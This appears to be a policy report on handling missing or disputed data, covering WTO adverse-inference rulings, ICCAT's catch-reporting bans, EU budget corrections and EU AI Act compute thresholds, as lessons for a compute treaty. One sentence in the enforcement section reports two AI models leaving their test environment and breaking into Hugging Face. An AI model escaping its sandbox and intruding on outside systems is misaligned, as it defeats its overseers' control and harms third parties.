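The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from dispute panels, considered deadlines and cooperation in US–Hot-Rolled Steel (2001), a case brought by Japan. Two Japanese steelmakers, Nippon Steel and NKK, sold some steel by actual weight and some by theoretical weight, calculated from its dimensions. The US Department of Commerce asked for a factor to convert one into the other. The companies first said they could not provide it, then did so after the deadline. Commerce rejected the late figures and used facts unfavourable to the companies for the affected sales.

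The Appellate Body ruled that Commerce could not reject the figures just because they were late. It had to consider whether they had still arrived within a reasonable period, which depends on:

- how much information the party submitted, and of what kind
- how hard it was to obtain
- whether the authority could verify and use it easily
- whether using it would prejudice other parties
- whether accepting it would prevent the authority from finishing quickly
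- how many days late it was

A third company, Kawasaki Steel, could not get the data Commerce wanted. Kawasaki owned half of California Steel Industries, which bought steel from Kawasaki, and Commerce asked for California Steel's resale prices and costs. But California Steel was one of the American producers that had asked for duties on Japanese steel, and it refused to help. Commerce decided that Kawasaki had not cooperated to the best of its ability, and again chose unfavourable facts. The Appellate Body disagreed, holding that a party can cooperate fully and still fail to obtain the information, and that cooperation also requires effort from the authority.

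A technical body could use a similar test to tell apart two governments that return the same blank compute questionnaire. It could check whether each government replied, explained what it lacked, asked its data centre operators for figures and offered a substitute such as electricity records. This would not reveal every false claim to lack data, but it relies on conduct that outsiders can observe.

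### Which facts can replace the missing ones

Mexico–Rice (2005) concerned duties on American long-grain white rice. Mexico's authority calculated zero margins for two exporters and 3.93% for a third. It gave every other exporter a margin of 10.18%, based on figures from the Mexican industry's complaint. These exporters included Producers Rice, which had told the authority it shipped no rice to Mexico in the period under investigation, and others that had never received a questionnaire.

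The Appellate Body found several faults in Mexico's approach. An authority cannot use facts available against an exporter it never asked for information. It must take account of any substantiated facts a party supplied, even if they are incomplete, and what it uses in place of the missing information should be a reasonable substitute. Mexico had used the complaint's figures without checking them against other sources. The annex's title, as quoted in the WTO's index of rulings, refers to the "best information available", and an authority can hardly know which information is best from only one source.

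The WTO also ruled against Mexico's trade law. If a company did not take part, did not supply information or had not exported in the period, the law required the authority to apply the highest margin based on the facts available. The authority could not consider whether that margin was a sensible estimate for the company.

### What a refusal can prove

US–Carbon Steel (India) (2014) dealt more directly with adverse inference. In several reviews of duties on Indian hot-rolled steel, the US Department of Commerce did not get answers from exporters or the Indian government about some subsidy programmes. It inferred that exporters had benefited from the programmes they had not answered questions about, and often used the highest subsidy rate it had calculated for a similar programme.

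The Appellate Body accepted that an authority may consider a party's refusal to cooperate when choosing facts to replace missing ones. But the authority must base its decision on facts, and a refusal to answer does not by itself establish the size of a subsidy. The authority also may not choose the worst facts to punish the party. India still failed to overturn the American statute, because the statute allowed Commerce to draw an adverse inference but did not require it to, whereas the Mexican law had left its authority no such choice.

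An example shows roughly where replacing missing data becomes punishment. An exporter charges $100 abroad, and its home price is unknown. The available estimates are $112 from a trade journal, $118 from official statistics, and $150 from the complaint, which offers no support for its figure. If the exporter lost its records in a fire, a figure near $115 seems fair. If it has the records and refuses to produce them, $118 is defensible, since a company whose records showed $112 would have good reason to produce them. Using $150 would be punishment unless the authority found evidence for it. The rulings leave open how far up the plausible range an authority may go, so figures between $118 and $150 remain arguable.

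The state in the opening example has an estimated 350,000 to 600,000 H100-equivalents. If its government refused to share its customs records, the same reasoning would allow a technical body to choose a figure near 600,000, but not one of 2 million.

However, the inference would be weaker for a government than for an exporter. A company that hides its prices usually does so because they would raise its duty. A government might hide a large total to avoid a higher tier, but it might also hide a small one to keep rivals from learning how little compute it has.

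### Adverse facts available in the United States

The US Department of Commerce calls its practice "adverse facts available". It first establishes that information is missing. If it then finds that the party failed to act to the best of its ability, it may choose replacement information that is unfavorable to that party.

American courts have allowed these rates to include some deterrence. Commerce gave the Italian pasta maker De Cecco a rate of 46.67%, taken from the complaint, and the courts rejected it. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the rate should be a reasonably accurate estimate of the company's actual rate, with some increase to discourage non-compliance. Congress loosened this limit in 2015. Commerce may now use the highest available rate without estimating what the rate would have been if the party had cooperated, or showing that the rate it uses reflects the party's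 "commercial reality".

The practice has fared worse at the WTO. Commerce routinely asked exporters whether they had received any other form of government assistance. If it later found assistance that a company had not mentioned, it inferred that the assistance was a subsidy subject to duties. In US–Supercalendered Paper (2020), a case brought by Canada, the Appellate Body upheld a panel's finding that this broke Article 12.7. A company's failure to mention assistance when asked a broad question was not evidence that the assistance met the legal definition of a subsidy. The United States refused to recognise the ruling as valid, arguing that the terms of the officials who made it had expired.

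A year later, a panel largely agreed with South Korea's complaints about American duties on its steel and transformers, which reached 60.81% for one transformer maker, but rejected its argument that the individual decisions amounted to a general unwritten rule. The United States appealed in March 2021. The Appellate Body had been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because Washington had blocked appointments, so the panel's findings never became binding. A compute treaty that let members use adverse inferences against one another would need an appeal body that a powerful member could not disable. Having a single technical body make all the estimates would at least prevent each government from developing its own practice.

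### The burden of proof when one side has the evidence

Withholding data does not by itself shift the burden of proof in a trade investigation. The domestic industry must supply some evidence of dumping or subsidies before a case can begin, and the authority must still base its conclusion on evidence. When an exporter withholds answers, the authority may rely on weaker evidence than it would otherwise need, and the exporter loses the chance to contradict that evidence with its own records.

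In a dispute between governments at the WTO, the party that asserts a fact normally has to prove it, as the Appellate Body held in US–Wool Shirts and Blouses (1997). This can be very hard if the other side has the documents. In Canada–Aircraft (1999), Brazil argued that Canada was subsidising exports of regional jets. The panel asked Canada how one airline's purchase was financed, and Canada refused to give details, citing confidentiality. The Appellate Body held that Canada had a duty to answer, and that a panel may draw an inference from a refusal. But it did not overturn the panel's decision to draw none, so Brazil lost that point.

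A discretionary power to draw inferences therefore gives only limited protection to the party without the evidence. Treaty drafters could instead require an inference when, for example, the state holds the figure, has received a specific request for it and has rejected an offer to keep it confidential. That would be more predictable, but it would restore some of the rigidity that caused Mexico's law to fail.

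### No data, no catch

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) bars members from retaining species whose catch they have not reported. Under Recommendation 11-15 (reproduced in ICCAT, 2014), the ban starts the year after a member fails to report its annual catch of a species and lasts until the secretariat receives the data. The rule extended an earlier one that covered only shortfin mako sharks, because members were failing to report other species too.

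The guidelines in ICCAT (2015), which the commission had tried out in 2013 and 2014, set out the yearly steps:

1. Members send their catch data, which are due by July of the following year.
2. The secretariat, with the commission's scientists, circulates a report marking each member's data for each stock as complete, incomplete or missing.
3. The Compliance Committee reviews the report at the annual meeting and tells members which species they may not keep from the next year.
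4. A banned member sends the missing data. The secretariat checks whether they are complete, consulting the chairs of the committee and the commission if necessary, and promptly tells the member if it can resume.
5. The committee reviews the decision at its next annual meeting and can reinstate the ban if it considers the data still incomplete.

A member that failed to report its 2024 catch could keep fishing through 2025 and would face a ban only in 2026. Once it supplied the data, it would not have to wait for another annual meeting. This division of labour seems sensible, since a missing report is easy to confirm and a political body decides only on the ban. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol's members had to decide as a group whether to withdraw a country's status.

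Members must also report zero catches, because a blank could mean either that a country caught no blue marlin or that nobody counted them. Members enter a 1 or a 0 for each combination of stock and fishing gear, which comes to 533 boxes on the guidelines' example form (41 stocks and 13 types of gear). A zero means that the country's vessels neither landed nor discarded any of the fish. A compute questionnaire could likewise require a government to enter "none" for each type of chip or size of data centre it does not have, so that inspectors would have a statement to test instead of a blank.

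The ban covers only keeping the fish, so a longline boat that hooks a banned species by accident has to throw it back, perhaps dead. The rule is therefore better at putting pressure on governments than at protecting fish.

### Who has faced a ban

ICCAT's *History of prohibitions applied under Rec. 11-15* covers bans for the data years 2013 to 2016, while ICCAT (2024) and ICCAT (2025) report on recent ones:

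| Meeting that led to the bans | Parties banned | Bans lifted in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 18 | 15 |
| 2017 | 6 | 4 |
| 2023 | 3 | at least 1 |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 |

Some administrations in the 2014 group were fairly well resourced, including South Korea, Mexico and Chinese Taipei (ICCAT's name for Taiwan). Chinese Taipei's ban covered only hammerhead and thresher sharks. Many of the gaps in the data may have been zeros that nobody had entered. On 24 March 2015 alone, the secretariat lifted the bans on South Korea, Mexico, Namibia, Curaçao and Equatorial Guinea.

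The ban lasted much longer for others. Barbados regained its rights in June 2017 and Vanuatu in October 2018, while the Philippines was still banned at the end of the period the history covers. This is possibly because the ban had little effect on the Philippines, which in 2025 had a quota for southern albacore but no large vessel registered to catch it. A compute rule that stopped non-reporting states from importing chips would likewise put no pressure on a state that was not buying any.

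The ban also depends on enforcement by the government that failed to report. In ICCAT's *Lettre concernant des questions d'application* (2023), a collection of letters to members, the committee's chair told Angola that it might have fished while under a ban. Angola had sent no catch statistics and had not answered the previous year's letter. The chair acknowledged some progress on Angola's annual report and strongly recommended that it ask for technical help, but warned that continued failure could lead to trade restrictions. In late 2025, ICCAT had no trade sanctions in force.

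### Did reporting improve?

The fall from 18 bans to two suggests it did, but some of the improvement probably came from members learning to fill in zeros. The latest figures are mixed. In October 2024, three members had sent no catch data for the previous year and ten had gaps. A year later, six had sent nothing, including Cuba, Gabon and the United Kingdom (for the British Virgin Islands), and five had gaps. Members can still report between October and the annual meeting, so these lists are longer than the lists of bans. The Gambia, for example, was on the October 2024 list but was not banned.

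Comparing annual reports with reports that carry no automatic ban gives better evidence for the rule. Members must also report their shortfin mako catches monthly, but for 2024 only two did so for the North Atlantic, and their reports added up to zero. The annual reports for the same stock and year totaled 938 tonnes, so members sent these figures even though they showed a collective catch of nearly four times the 250-tonne limit. However, an annual form is less work than twelve monthly ones, so the ban may not explain the whole difference.

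The annual data have not improved steadily and still have large gaps in some years. ICCAT publishes two totals for Atlantic sailfish, one from members' reports alone and one that includes its scientists' estimates of unreported catches. In the eastern Atlantic, the estimates made up about 30% of the total in 2018, no more than about 1% in each year from 2020 to 2022, 30% again in 2023 and 7% in 2024. A ban on a member does not remove the need for an estimate, because ICCAT still has to know how many fish died.

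The rule tests whether data are complete but not whether they are accurate. The secretariat can lift a ban once every field contains a number, so a government under pressure might be tempted to enter zeros or guesses. A treaty that made reporting a condition of chip imports would have the same problem unless it also required checks on a sample of the reports.

### States that cannot report

Recommendation 11-15 makes no exception for a government that lacks the staff to count its catch. WTO law is more lenient, at least as written. Authorities must take account of the difficulties that parties, especially small companies, have in supplying information, and give whatever help is practicable. If an exporter has done its best, the authority may still replace its missing figures but should not draw an adverse inference.

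Countries that fail to report often seem to lack the capacity to do so, judging by which ones keep appearing on ICCAT's lists. Guinea-Bissau was banned from keeping any species after failing to report for 2016, and faced bans again after the 2023 and 2024 meetings. Sierra Leone has been banned several times and had sent no data for 2024 by October 2025. Guinea-Bissau, Cabo Verde and São Tomé and Príncipe, which have all faced tuna bans, were also three of the four countries that had never reported ozone data by 2003, and they had little obvious reason to conceal both kinds of data.

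Developing countries also object to the amount of paperwork. According to ICCAT's *Report of the Intersessional Meeting* (2026), Senegal told a committee meeting in June 2026 that the volume of documents was a greater burden for developing countries and small delegations. Guatemala wanted to remove redundant requirements and concentrate on substance, including data on catches and fishing effort. Japan said the existing system for following up non-compliance was not yet fully working, and that members should find out why before creating new mechanisms.

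One reply is to offer assistance. ICCAT's list of decisions for 2013 includes a fund to build scientific capacity in developing member states. The form members use to answer the chair's letters, which ICCAT publishes with the replies, has space for mitigating circumstances and requests for help. But more than a decade later, some of the same countries still miss their deadlines. As with the ozone treaty's paid consultants, outside help may produce one good return without leaving the country with an office that can produce the next.

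Notice is another safeguard. Annex II requires an authority to give warning before it uses other facts, and ICCAT's secretariat circulates its list of gaps before the committee decides on bans. Notice helps a government that has overlooked a form or a box, as many of the 2014 group may have done, but it doesn't help one that has no staff to count fish at the docks.

Accepting partial data probably helps states with weak administrations most. A WTO authority should use whatever reliable figures a party can supply, and ICCAT bans only the species for which data are missing. A compute treaty could let a state that cannot count all its chips report its largest data centres and its customs records, and restrict only the categories it leaves blank. A restriction on chip imports would be easier to enforce than a fishing ban, because the few states that make or export advanced chips could apply it.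 This would give them considerable power over states that had merely missed a deadline, which is a good reason to copy ICCAT's rule letting the secretariat lift a ban as soon as the data arrive.

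## EU budget contributions: correcting past years when national income is revised

When a member of the European Union revises its national income for past years, the EU recalculates what that country should have paid in those years and charges or refunds the difference. The UN fixes its scale for three years and never settles past differences, and the Montreal Protocol does not let a correction change a country's class for a past year. The EU's approach is more accurate, but it can produce large bills at short notice. In October 2014, for example, the EU asked the United Kingdom to pay an extra €2.1 billion within about six weeks.

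Most of the EU's revenue comes from contributions proportional to each member's gross national income (GNI). These contributions came to €116 billion in 2021, about two-thirds of all revenue, according to The Brussels Times' *EU watchdog calls for more focused checks of payments to budget*.

### From forecast to final figure

Members first pay based on a forecast of their national income. Each May, the European Commission, the EU's executive, agrees with governments on an estimate of every member's income for the following year, according to Wired-Gov's *Revision of Member States' GNI contribution* (2014), a reprint of the Commission's own explanation. The budget then sets one rate for all members by taking the amount still needed after other revenue and dividing it by their total forecast income. At the 2021 rate of 0.84%, a country with a forecast income of €500 billion would have owed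 €4.2 billion, or €350 million a month. If its income turned out to be €510 billion, it would have owed another €84 million.

Ministers set the present payment date in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU, Euratom) No 609/2014* (2022). The timetable for the 2024 budget looks like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission and members agree on forecasts of 2024 income |
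| January to December 2024 | Members pay one-twelfth of their contribution each month |
| Before 1 October 2025 | Members report their actual 2024 income and any changes to earlier years |
| Before 1 February 2026 | The Commission tells each member its balance |
| March 2027 | Members pay what they owe or receive refunds |
| 30 November 2028 | The year closes |

The October deadline is in a report by the European Commission (2022). The Commission can also remove some of the error early by proposing new forecasts during the year, as it did in its second draft amending budget for 2026 (European Commission, 2026).

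The EU does not keep the extra money from upward revisions, because it has already raised what the budget needed. It returns the money to all members in proportion to their income, including the members that paid it. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU, Euratom) No 609/2014* (2014), as amended in 2016, combines the two steps:

net amount = *A* − *s* × *T*

Here *A* is the member's own correction, *T* is the total of all members' corrections and *s* is the member's current share of total income. The net amounts add up to zero.

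### A budget with two members

Suppose a union has two members, each with a forecast income of €1,000 billion, and a budget of €20 billion a year. The rate is 1%, and each member pays €10 billion. Three years later, statisticians find that the first member's income was 5% higher than forecast in every year. In billions of euros, the correction is:

| | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
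| Paid each year | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Revised income each year | 1,050 | 1,000 |
| Extra charge for three years | 1.50 | 0 |
| Share of the €1.50 billion returned | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Net amount | +0.73 | −0.73 |

The first member pays €0.73 billion, what it would have paid over the three years if the forecasts had been right. The match is exact only if the members' shares of income have not changed since. If the first member's share had grown from 51% to 60% by the time of the correction, it would get €0.90 billion back and pay only €0.60 billion.

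### Reservations on past years

A year closes to corrections on 30 November of the fourth year after it ends. Later changes to that year's national income count only on points that the Commission or the member state flagged as doubtful before then, in a formal notice called a reservation.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, checks members' sources and methods in cycles of several years. Eurostat's *Note on GNI reservations* (2021) describes the main types of reservation. Some concern one item in one country's accounts, such as a poor estimate of rents. Others cover an issue that affects several countries, or a stage of the checks that Eurostat has not finished. The Commission can place a general reservation in exceptional cases, such as when a member fails to submit the required description of its methods.

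Each reservation specifies the years it covers, and the Commission sets a deadline for dealing with it. Eurostat ignores an issue if the member shows with figures that it affects less than 0.1% of GNI. Once Eurostat accepts the member's revised estimate, the Commission lifts the reservation. If the member misses the deadline, it may have to pay interest on the resulting correction.

Reservations can last for years. Eurostat's checks under the previous accounting standard led to 340 of them, some placed in 2012 or earlier. By November 2017 the Commission had lifted all but one, which concerned Greece (Eurostat, 2017). The 2016–2019 cycle led to about 300 more. The European Court of Auditors' *GNI-based payments to EU budget* warns that countries could still have to pay more because of the issues left open. After the UK left the EU, the Commission still had until 30 November 2024 to place reservations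 on British figures for years up to 2020.

### The bills of 2014

On 17 October 2014 the Commission told governments roughly what they would owe on 1 December. The European Commission's *Information note for Member States on VAT and GNI balances* (2014) gives provisional amounts, which include small corrections to contributions based on value added tax. In millions of euros, the largest members and the Netherlands faced these:

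| Member | Own corrections | Share of money returned | Net amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +3,616.5 | −1,491.2 | +2,125.3 |
| Netherlands | +1,103.4 | −460.7 | +642.7 |
| Italy | +1,502.3 | −1,162.2 | +340.1 |
| Germany | +1,359.0 | −2,138.2 | −779.2 |
| France | +562.3 | −1,578.6 | −1,016.3 |

Nine members had to pay and 19 were due a refund. Germany was due a refund even though its national income had been revised upward, because its share of all members' corrections was larger than its own charge. The returned money also included €420 million from a higher forecast of customs revenue.

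At the time, members had to pay their own corrections on 1 December, but the return depended on a separate amending budget that might not take effect until January or February. Britain could therefore have had to pay €3.6 billion and wait two months to get €1.5 billion of it back.

The amounts were so large because Eurostat and the members had settled many old reservations at once. The corrections went back to 2002 for most members and to 1995 for one. Eurostat's *Summary Quality Reports on Revisions to GNI Data 2014* (2014) shows that the revisions raised Britain's national income by between 1.3% and 3.9%, depending on the year. The increases for 2002 to 2009 came from settling reservations, mainly on non-profit institutions, illegal activities and construction that organisations carried out for their own use.

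Revisions raised Dutch national income for 2010 by 8.1%, mostly because statisticians had new sources such as tax registers, but raised the 2009 figure by only 0.8%. The older accounts had presumably understated the economy in 2009 as well. But 2009 had closed except for points under reservation, so the time limit probably saved the Netherlands from a much larger bill. The year 2010 would also have closed, on 1 October 2014, if the Commission had not placed a reservation that September on all 27 longer-standing members' accounts for that year.

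Members were also switching to a new accounting standard that counts research spending as investment, which would have raised British income by a further 2%. Eurostat removed this effect because the budget rules still used the old definition. A compute treaty could likewise reopen past years to add chips that a state had missed, but not to change how many H100-equivalents a chip counts for.

### Protests, the British rebate and a later deadline

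The Dutch government said it would pay if the figures were right. Its finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, waited for statistics experts to answer questions in parliament and then accepted the bill, according to DutchNews.nl (2014). When Britain protested, the EU's budget commissioner, Jacek Dominik, replied that member states supplied the data themselves and had never questioned the procedure before, The Parliament Magazine's *EU budget commissioner defends payment adjustments* reports.

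In November the British finance minister, George Osborne, announced that Britain would pay £850 million instead of £1.7 billion (€2.1 billion). It would pay in two interest-free instalments in 2015, according to *EU Commission now slaps down George Osborne over EU budget claim* (2014), a report on the left-wing British site Left Foot Forward.

The lower figure came from the British rebate. Since the 1980s the EU had refunded part of the gap between what Britain paid into the budget and what the EU spent there. The surcharge widened that gap and therefore raised the rebate. The other members financed the rebate, so they bore about half of the surcharge.

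Parliament's Treasury Committee concluded that Osborne had not halved the bill. In the UK Parliament's *Treasury Committee publishes Report on the UK's EU Budget Contributions* (2015), the committee's chairman says that EU law set out the rebate calculation, so it should have been clear that the rebate would apply. In a reply quoted by The Herald, the Treasury insisted that it had won the reduction in a hard negotiation. The committee credited Osborne with the delay. Even at 2% interest, a six-month delay on £850 million is worth only about £8.5 million, so the main benefits were probably political advantage and more time to plan.

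The delay required a change in the law. The European Parliament's *System of the European Communities' own resources* (2014) records that ministers amended the rules on 18 December, more than two weeks after the original deadline, to let member states pay later in specific circumstances.

### The current rules

That amendment was temporary. The European Commission (2015) proposed a broader reform, citing the "unprecedented size" of the 2014 corrections. Members had about six weeks' notice in 2014. The 2016 rules moved payment to June and gave them at least four months. Since the 2022 reform they have had at least 13 months, enough for a government to include the amount in its next annual budget.

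The EU charges no interest for the years before a bill falls due, but it charges a high rate on late payments. For members that use the euro, the rate is the European Central Bank's main rate (or zero if that is negative) plus 2.5 percentage points, plus 0.25 points for each month of delay. If the central bank's rate is 2%, a member that pays a year late owes interest at 7.5% for the whole year. The 2022 reform lowered the maximum addition from 16 points to 14.

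National income figures still change noticeably. The Brussels Times reports revisions to 2020 data ranging from −2% for the Netherlands to +2.9% for Poland. At the 2021 rate, a member whose national income of €500 billion was revised up by 2.9% would owe about €122 million more, before the EU returned any of it. The corrections move money between members but raise none overall, and the Council's revenue table for the 2026 budget has only a placeholder for balances and adjustments in both 2025 and 2026.

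### Accuracy and finality

The argument for correcting every past year is strongest when members share a fixed cost, because if one pays too little, the others pay too much. Without corrections, a government could also gain by keeping its early figures low and raising them after it has paid.

The EU's system reduces this gain but does not remove it, because a correction carries no interest for the years before it is due. The money Britain should have paid for 2002 was in effect an interest-free loan for 12 years. If prices rose by 2% a year, each €100 it paid in 2014 was worth €79 in 2002 money. Charging interest from the original year would remove this advantage but also penalise governments whose statisticians had made an honest mistake.

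Governments need to treat old accounts as settled. They have already spent the money, and a later government may have to replace it. Evidence also becomes harder to obtain, since EU members normally have to keep the documents supporting their national income figures only until the year closes. Membership can also change, as when Croatia joined in July 2013. It was due to receive about €30 million of the money returned in 2014, although most of the corrections concerned years before it joined.

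The EU already treats some smaller items as final. For example, when a member does not take part in a common policy, the EU calculates its refund once and never revises it if the income figures change. This saves work where a correction would make little difference.

Time limits and delayed payment both make corrections easier to bear, but they divide the cost differently. In the two-member example, closing the first year without a correction would permanently cost the second member €0.24 billion. At 3% interest, giving the first member another year to pay the full €0.73 billion would cost the second member only about €22 million. If the main objection is that governments cannot plan for a sudden bill, longer notice or instalments are therefore a much cheaper solution than closing the year. A time limit is easier to justify when the records are gone or the membership has changed.

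Reservations weaken the time limit because the Commission can decide on its own to keep a year open, as it did for 2010 only weeks before the limit expired. A reservation creates less uncertainty if it names the disputed item and sets a deadline. A compute treaty could likewise keep the figure for one disputed data centre open and settle the rest of a state's total for that year.

However, the EU's 0.1% cut-off would work badly for tiers because the effect of an error would depend on how close the state was to a threshold. A technical body could instead reserve its position only on items large enough to change the state's tier.

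## Compute thresholds in the EU AI Act, US chip export rules and a draft AI agreement

Under the EU AI Act, the amount of compute used to train an AI model can change its developer's obligations. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into groups. A draft agreement on superintelligence, published in November 2025, would limit training and put nearly all AI chips under supervision. None of the three sorts countries into tiers by AI compute, but each has rules that affect what happens when a figure is missing or in doubt.

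### The EU presumption above 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 51 puts a model in a more strictly regulated class, "systemic risk", if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

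The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies these rules. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Developers allocate computing power before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start. If the estimate is above the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, they must keep tracking the computing power they use in case the model crosses the threshold later.

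A compute treaty could adopt this kind of early notice by having states report the chips they have on order. The technical body would then know of a likely tier change before the chips were running.

### How developers estimate training compute

The guidelines describe two methods. The first starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

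Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the developer achieves. An H100's peak is about 989 trillion operations a second, so training a model on 5,000 H100s for 50 days at 50% utilisation uses 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. At 45% utilisation, the total is 0.96 × 10^25 FLOP, just below it.

The second method estimates training compute from the size of the model and its training data. For many large language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text in the training data). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP.

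The developer also has to know what to count. If it generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It does not have to count the compute for failed experiments whose results it discards, or for training a larger model whose outputs it uses to teach a smaller one. Two honest developers could therefore report quite different totals if they read these rules differently.

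Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. This margin is much narrower than Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind's compute, but the true figure could still be on the other side of the threshold from the reported one. A reported 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, and a reported 1.3 × 10^25 could be as low as 9.1 × 10^24. The Commission asks for the developer's best judgement and a record of its assumptions, not a conservative estimate. A developer with a choice of reasonable assumptions could therefore pick the ones that keep it below the threshold.

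### When a developer cannot know the figure

The guidelines directly address one case where a compute figure may be unknown. A company that further trains another developer's model normally becomes legally responsible for the new version if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute, but the original developer may not have disclosed that amount.

If the company cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses the threshold for the original model's class instead. For a systemic-risk model this is 10^25 FLOP, so the company becomes responsible once it uses more than a third of that, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For other general-purpose models it is 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission normally considers a model general-purpose.

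Suppose the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the company adds 5 × 10^24, or about 8%. If the company knows the original figure, the added compute is well below the limit of 2 × 10^25 and the company has no new duties. If it doesn't know the original figure, the added compute exceeds the substitute limit and the company takes on the duties for a systemic-risk model.

The substitute for a missing compute figure is usually the lowest value consistent with the original model's class. This disadvantages the company that lacks the data, but not the developer that kept it secret. Kawasaki Steel was in a similar position when its American affiliate refused to give it data. A state whose data centres belong to foreign cloud companies could face the same problem, so a compute treaty would do better to require disclosure from whoever holds the figure.

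The substitute can also favour a company that does not know the original figure. The Commission can put a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP in the stricter class because of its capabilities, and the company then gets a higher limit than one that knows the figure.

### Rebuttal, designation and reassessment

A developer that notifies the Commission can argue that its model is an exception. The developer bears the burden of proof and should submit evidence such as test results or forecasts of the model's performance. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a powerful model safe, because the developer would still have to maintain those safeguards. Before rejecting a developer's arguments, the Commission must send a draft decision and let the developer respond.

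The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides, so the stricter class in effect applies provisionally. This gives developers no reason to prolong a dispute, but it burdens developers with a good case. The guidelines set no deadline for the decision, and a successful developer is free of the duties only from the day it hears the result.

An acceptance is also provisional in a sense. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if the information turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

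The Commission can also put a model in the stricter class itself, which the Act calls designation. It can do so when a developer has failed to notify it, or when a model has equivalent capabilities or impact under other criteria. In the second case it may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The starting date of the duties depends on the route:

| Situation | Effect on the stricter duties |
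|---|---|
| The developer notifies the Commission that its model is over the threshold | They start when the model crosses the threshold |
| The developer fails to notify, and the Commission designates the model | They start when the model crossed the threshold, and the Commission may fine the developer |
| The Commission designates a model on other criteria | They start when the developer learns of the decision |
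| The Commission accepts the developer's arguments | They end when the developer learns of the decision |

The Commission therefore backdates the duties only if the developer should have known about them. A compute treaty could likewise backdate a higher tier for a state that withheld its figures, but not for one whose compute the technical body had underestimated. Backdating would have limited practical effect, because a state cannot admit inspectors retroactively. It would mainly establish that the state had been in breach.

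The power to designate models below the threshold matters because compute is an imperfect measure of capability. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model then close to the frontier, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. They also cite research finding that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, two years after a 10^25 FLOP model, a developer could match it with about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission can change the threshold and add other indicators to keep up with such changes.

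A developer whose model the Commission has designated on the other criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal. It must give new reasons that have arisen since the decision. Waiting may help its case, because the Commission expects the standard for the "most advanced" models to rise. Treaty thresholds fixed in chips would not rise on their own, so nearly all growing states would eventually reach the top tier unless members raised the thresholds.

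### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team of that size will probably have to accept most developers' figures and check only a few in depth.

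The Commission also depends on companies to tell it about problems. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

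The EU amended the Act in 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the changes postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028. High-risk systems are a separate category from general-purpose models, and enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models went ahead in August 2026.

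The Act is easier to apply than a compute treaty would be. A developer can keep records of its own training runs, whereas a government would have to count chips held by many companies, some of them foreign. The Commission can also keep a company out of a valuable market, while a treaty's technical body would have to rely on its members to impose a comparable penalty.

### The Diffusion Rule's default group

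The United States tried a system that needed no figure from the importing country. In January 2025 its export control agency, BIS, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three groups:

- The first contained the United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Exporters could send them advanced chips with few restrictions.
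- Countries under a US arms embargo, along with Macau, were in the most restricted group. BIS would normally refuse licences for them. China and Russia were both in this group.
- Every country on neither list fell into the middle group, which included India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates.

Most middle-group countries could each import chips equivalent to about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count towards the cap.

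BIS could apply this rule without knowing how many chips a country already had, because BIS had its own licence records. A country that reported nothing got the same allowance as one with excellent statistics, so countries had nothing to gain by hiding their totals. But the allowance did not depend on need or existing capacity, so India, with over 1.4 billion people, had the same basic cap as Malta, with about half a million.

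The cap was also small compared with the industry's growth. The state in the opening example went from 100,000 to 260,000 H100-equivalents in one year. If it had to import all its chips under the basic cap, the 160,000 it added would have been more than three times its three-year allowance.

A country could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States on technology security. Companies that met security requirements could also apply for approved status. A company headquartered in the middle group could then buy up to about 320,000 advanced chips over two years. Companies from the first group could build data centres in the middle group outside the national caps if they kept no more than 7% of their AI compute in any one of these countries and no more than 25% in total outside the first group.

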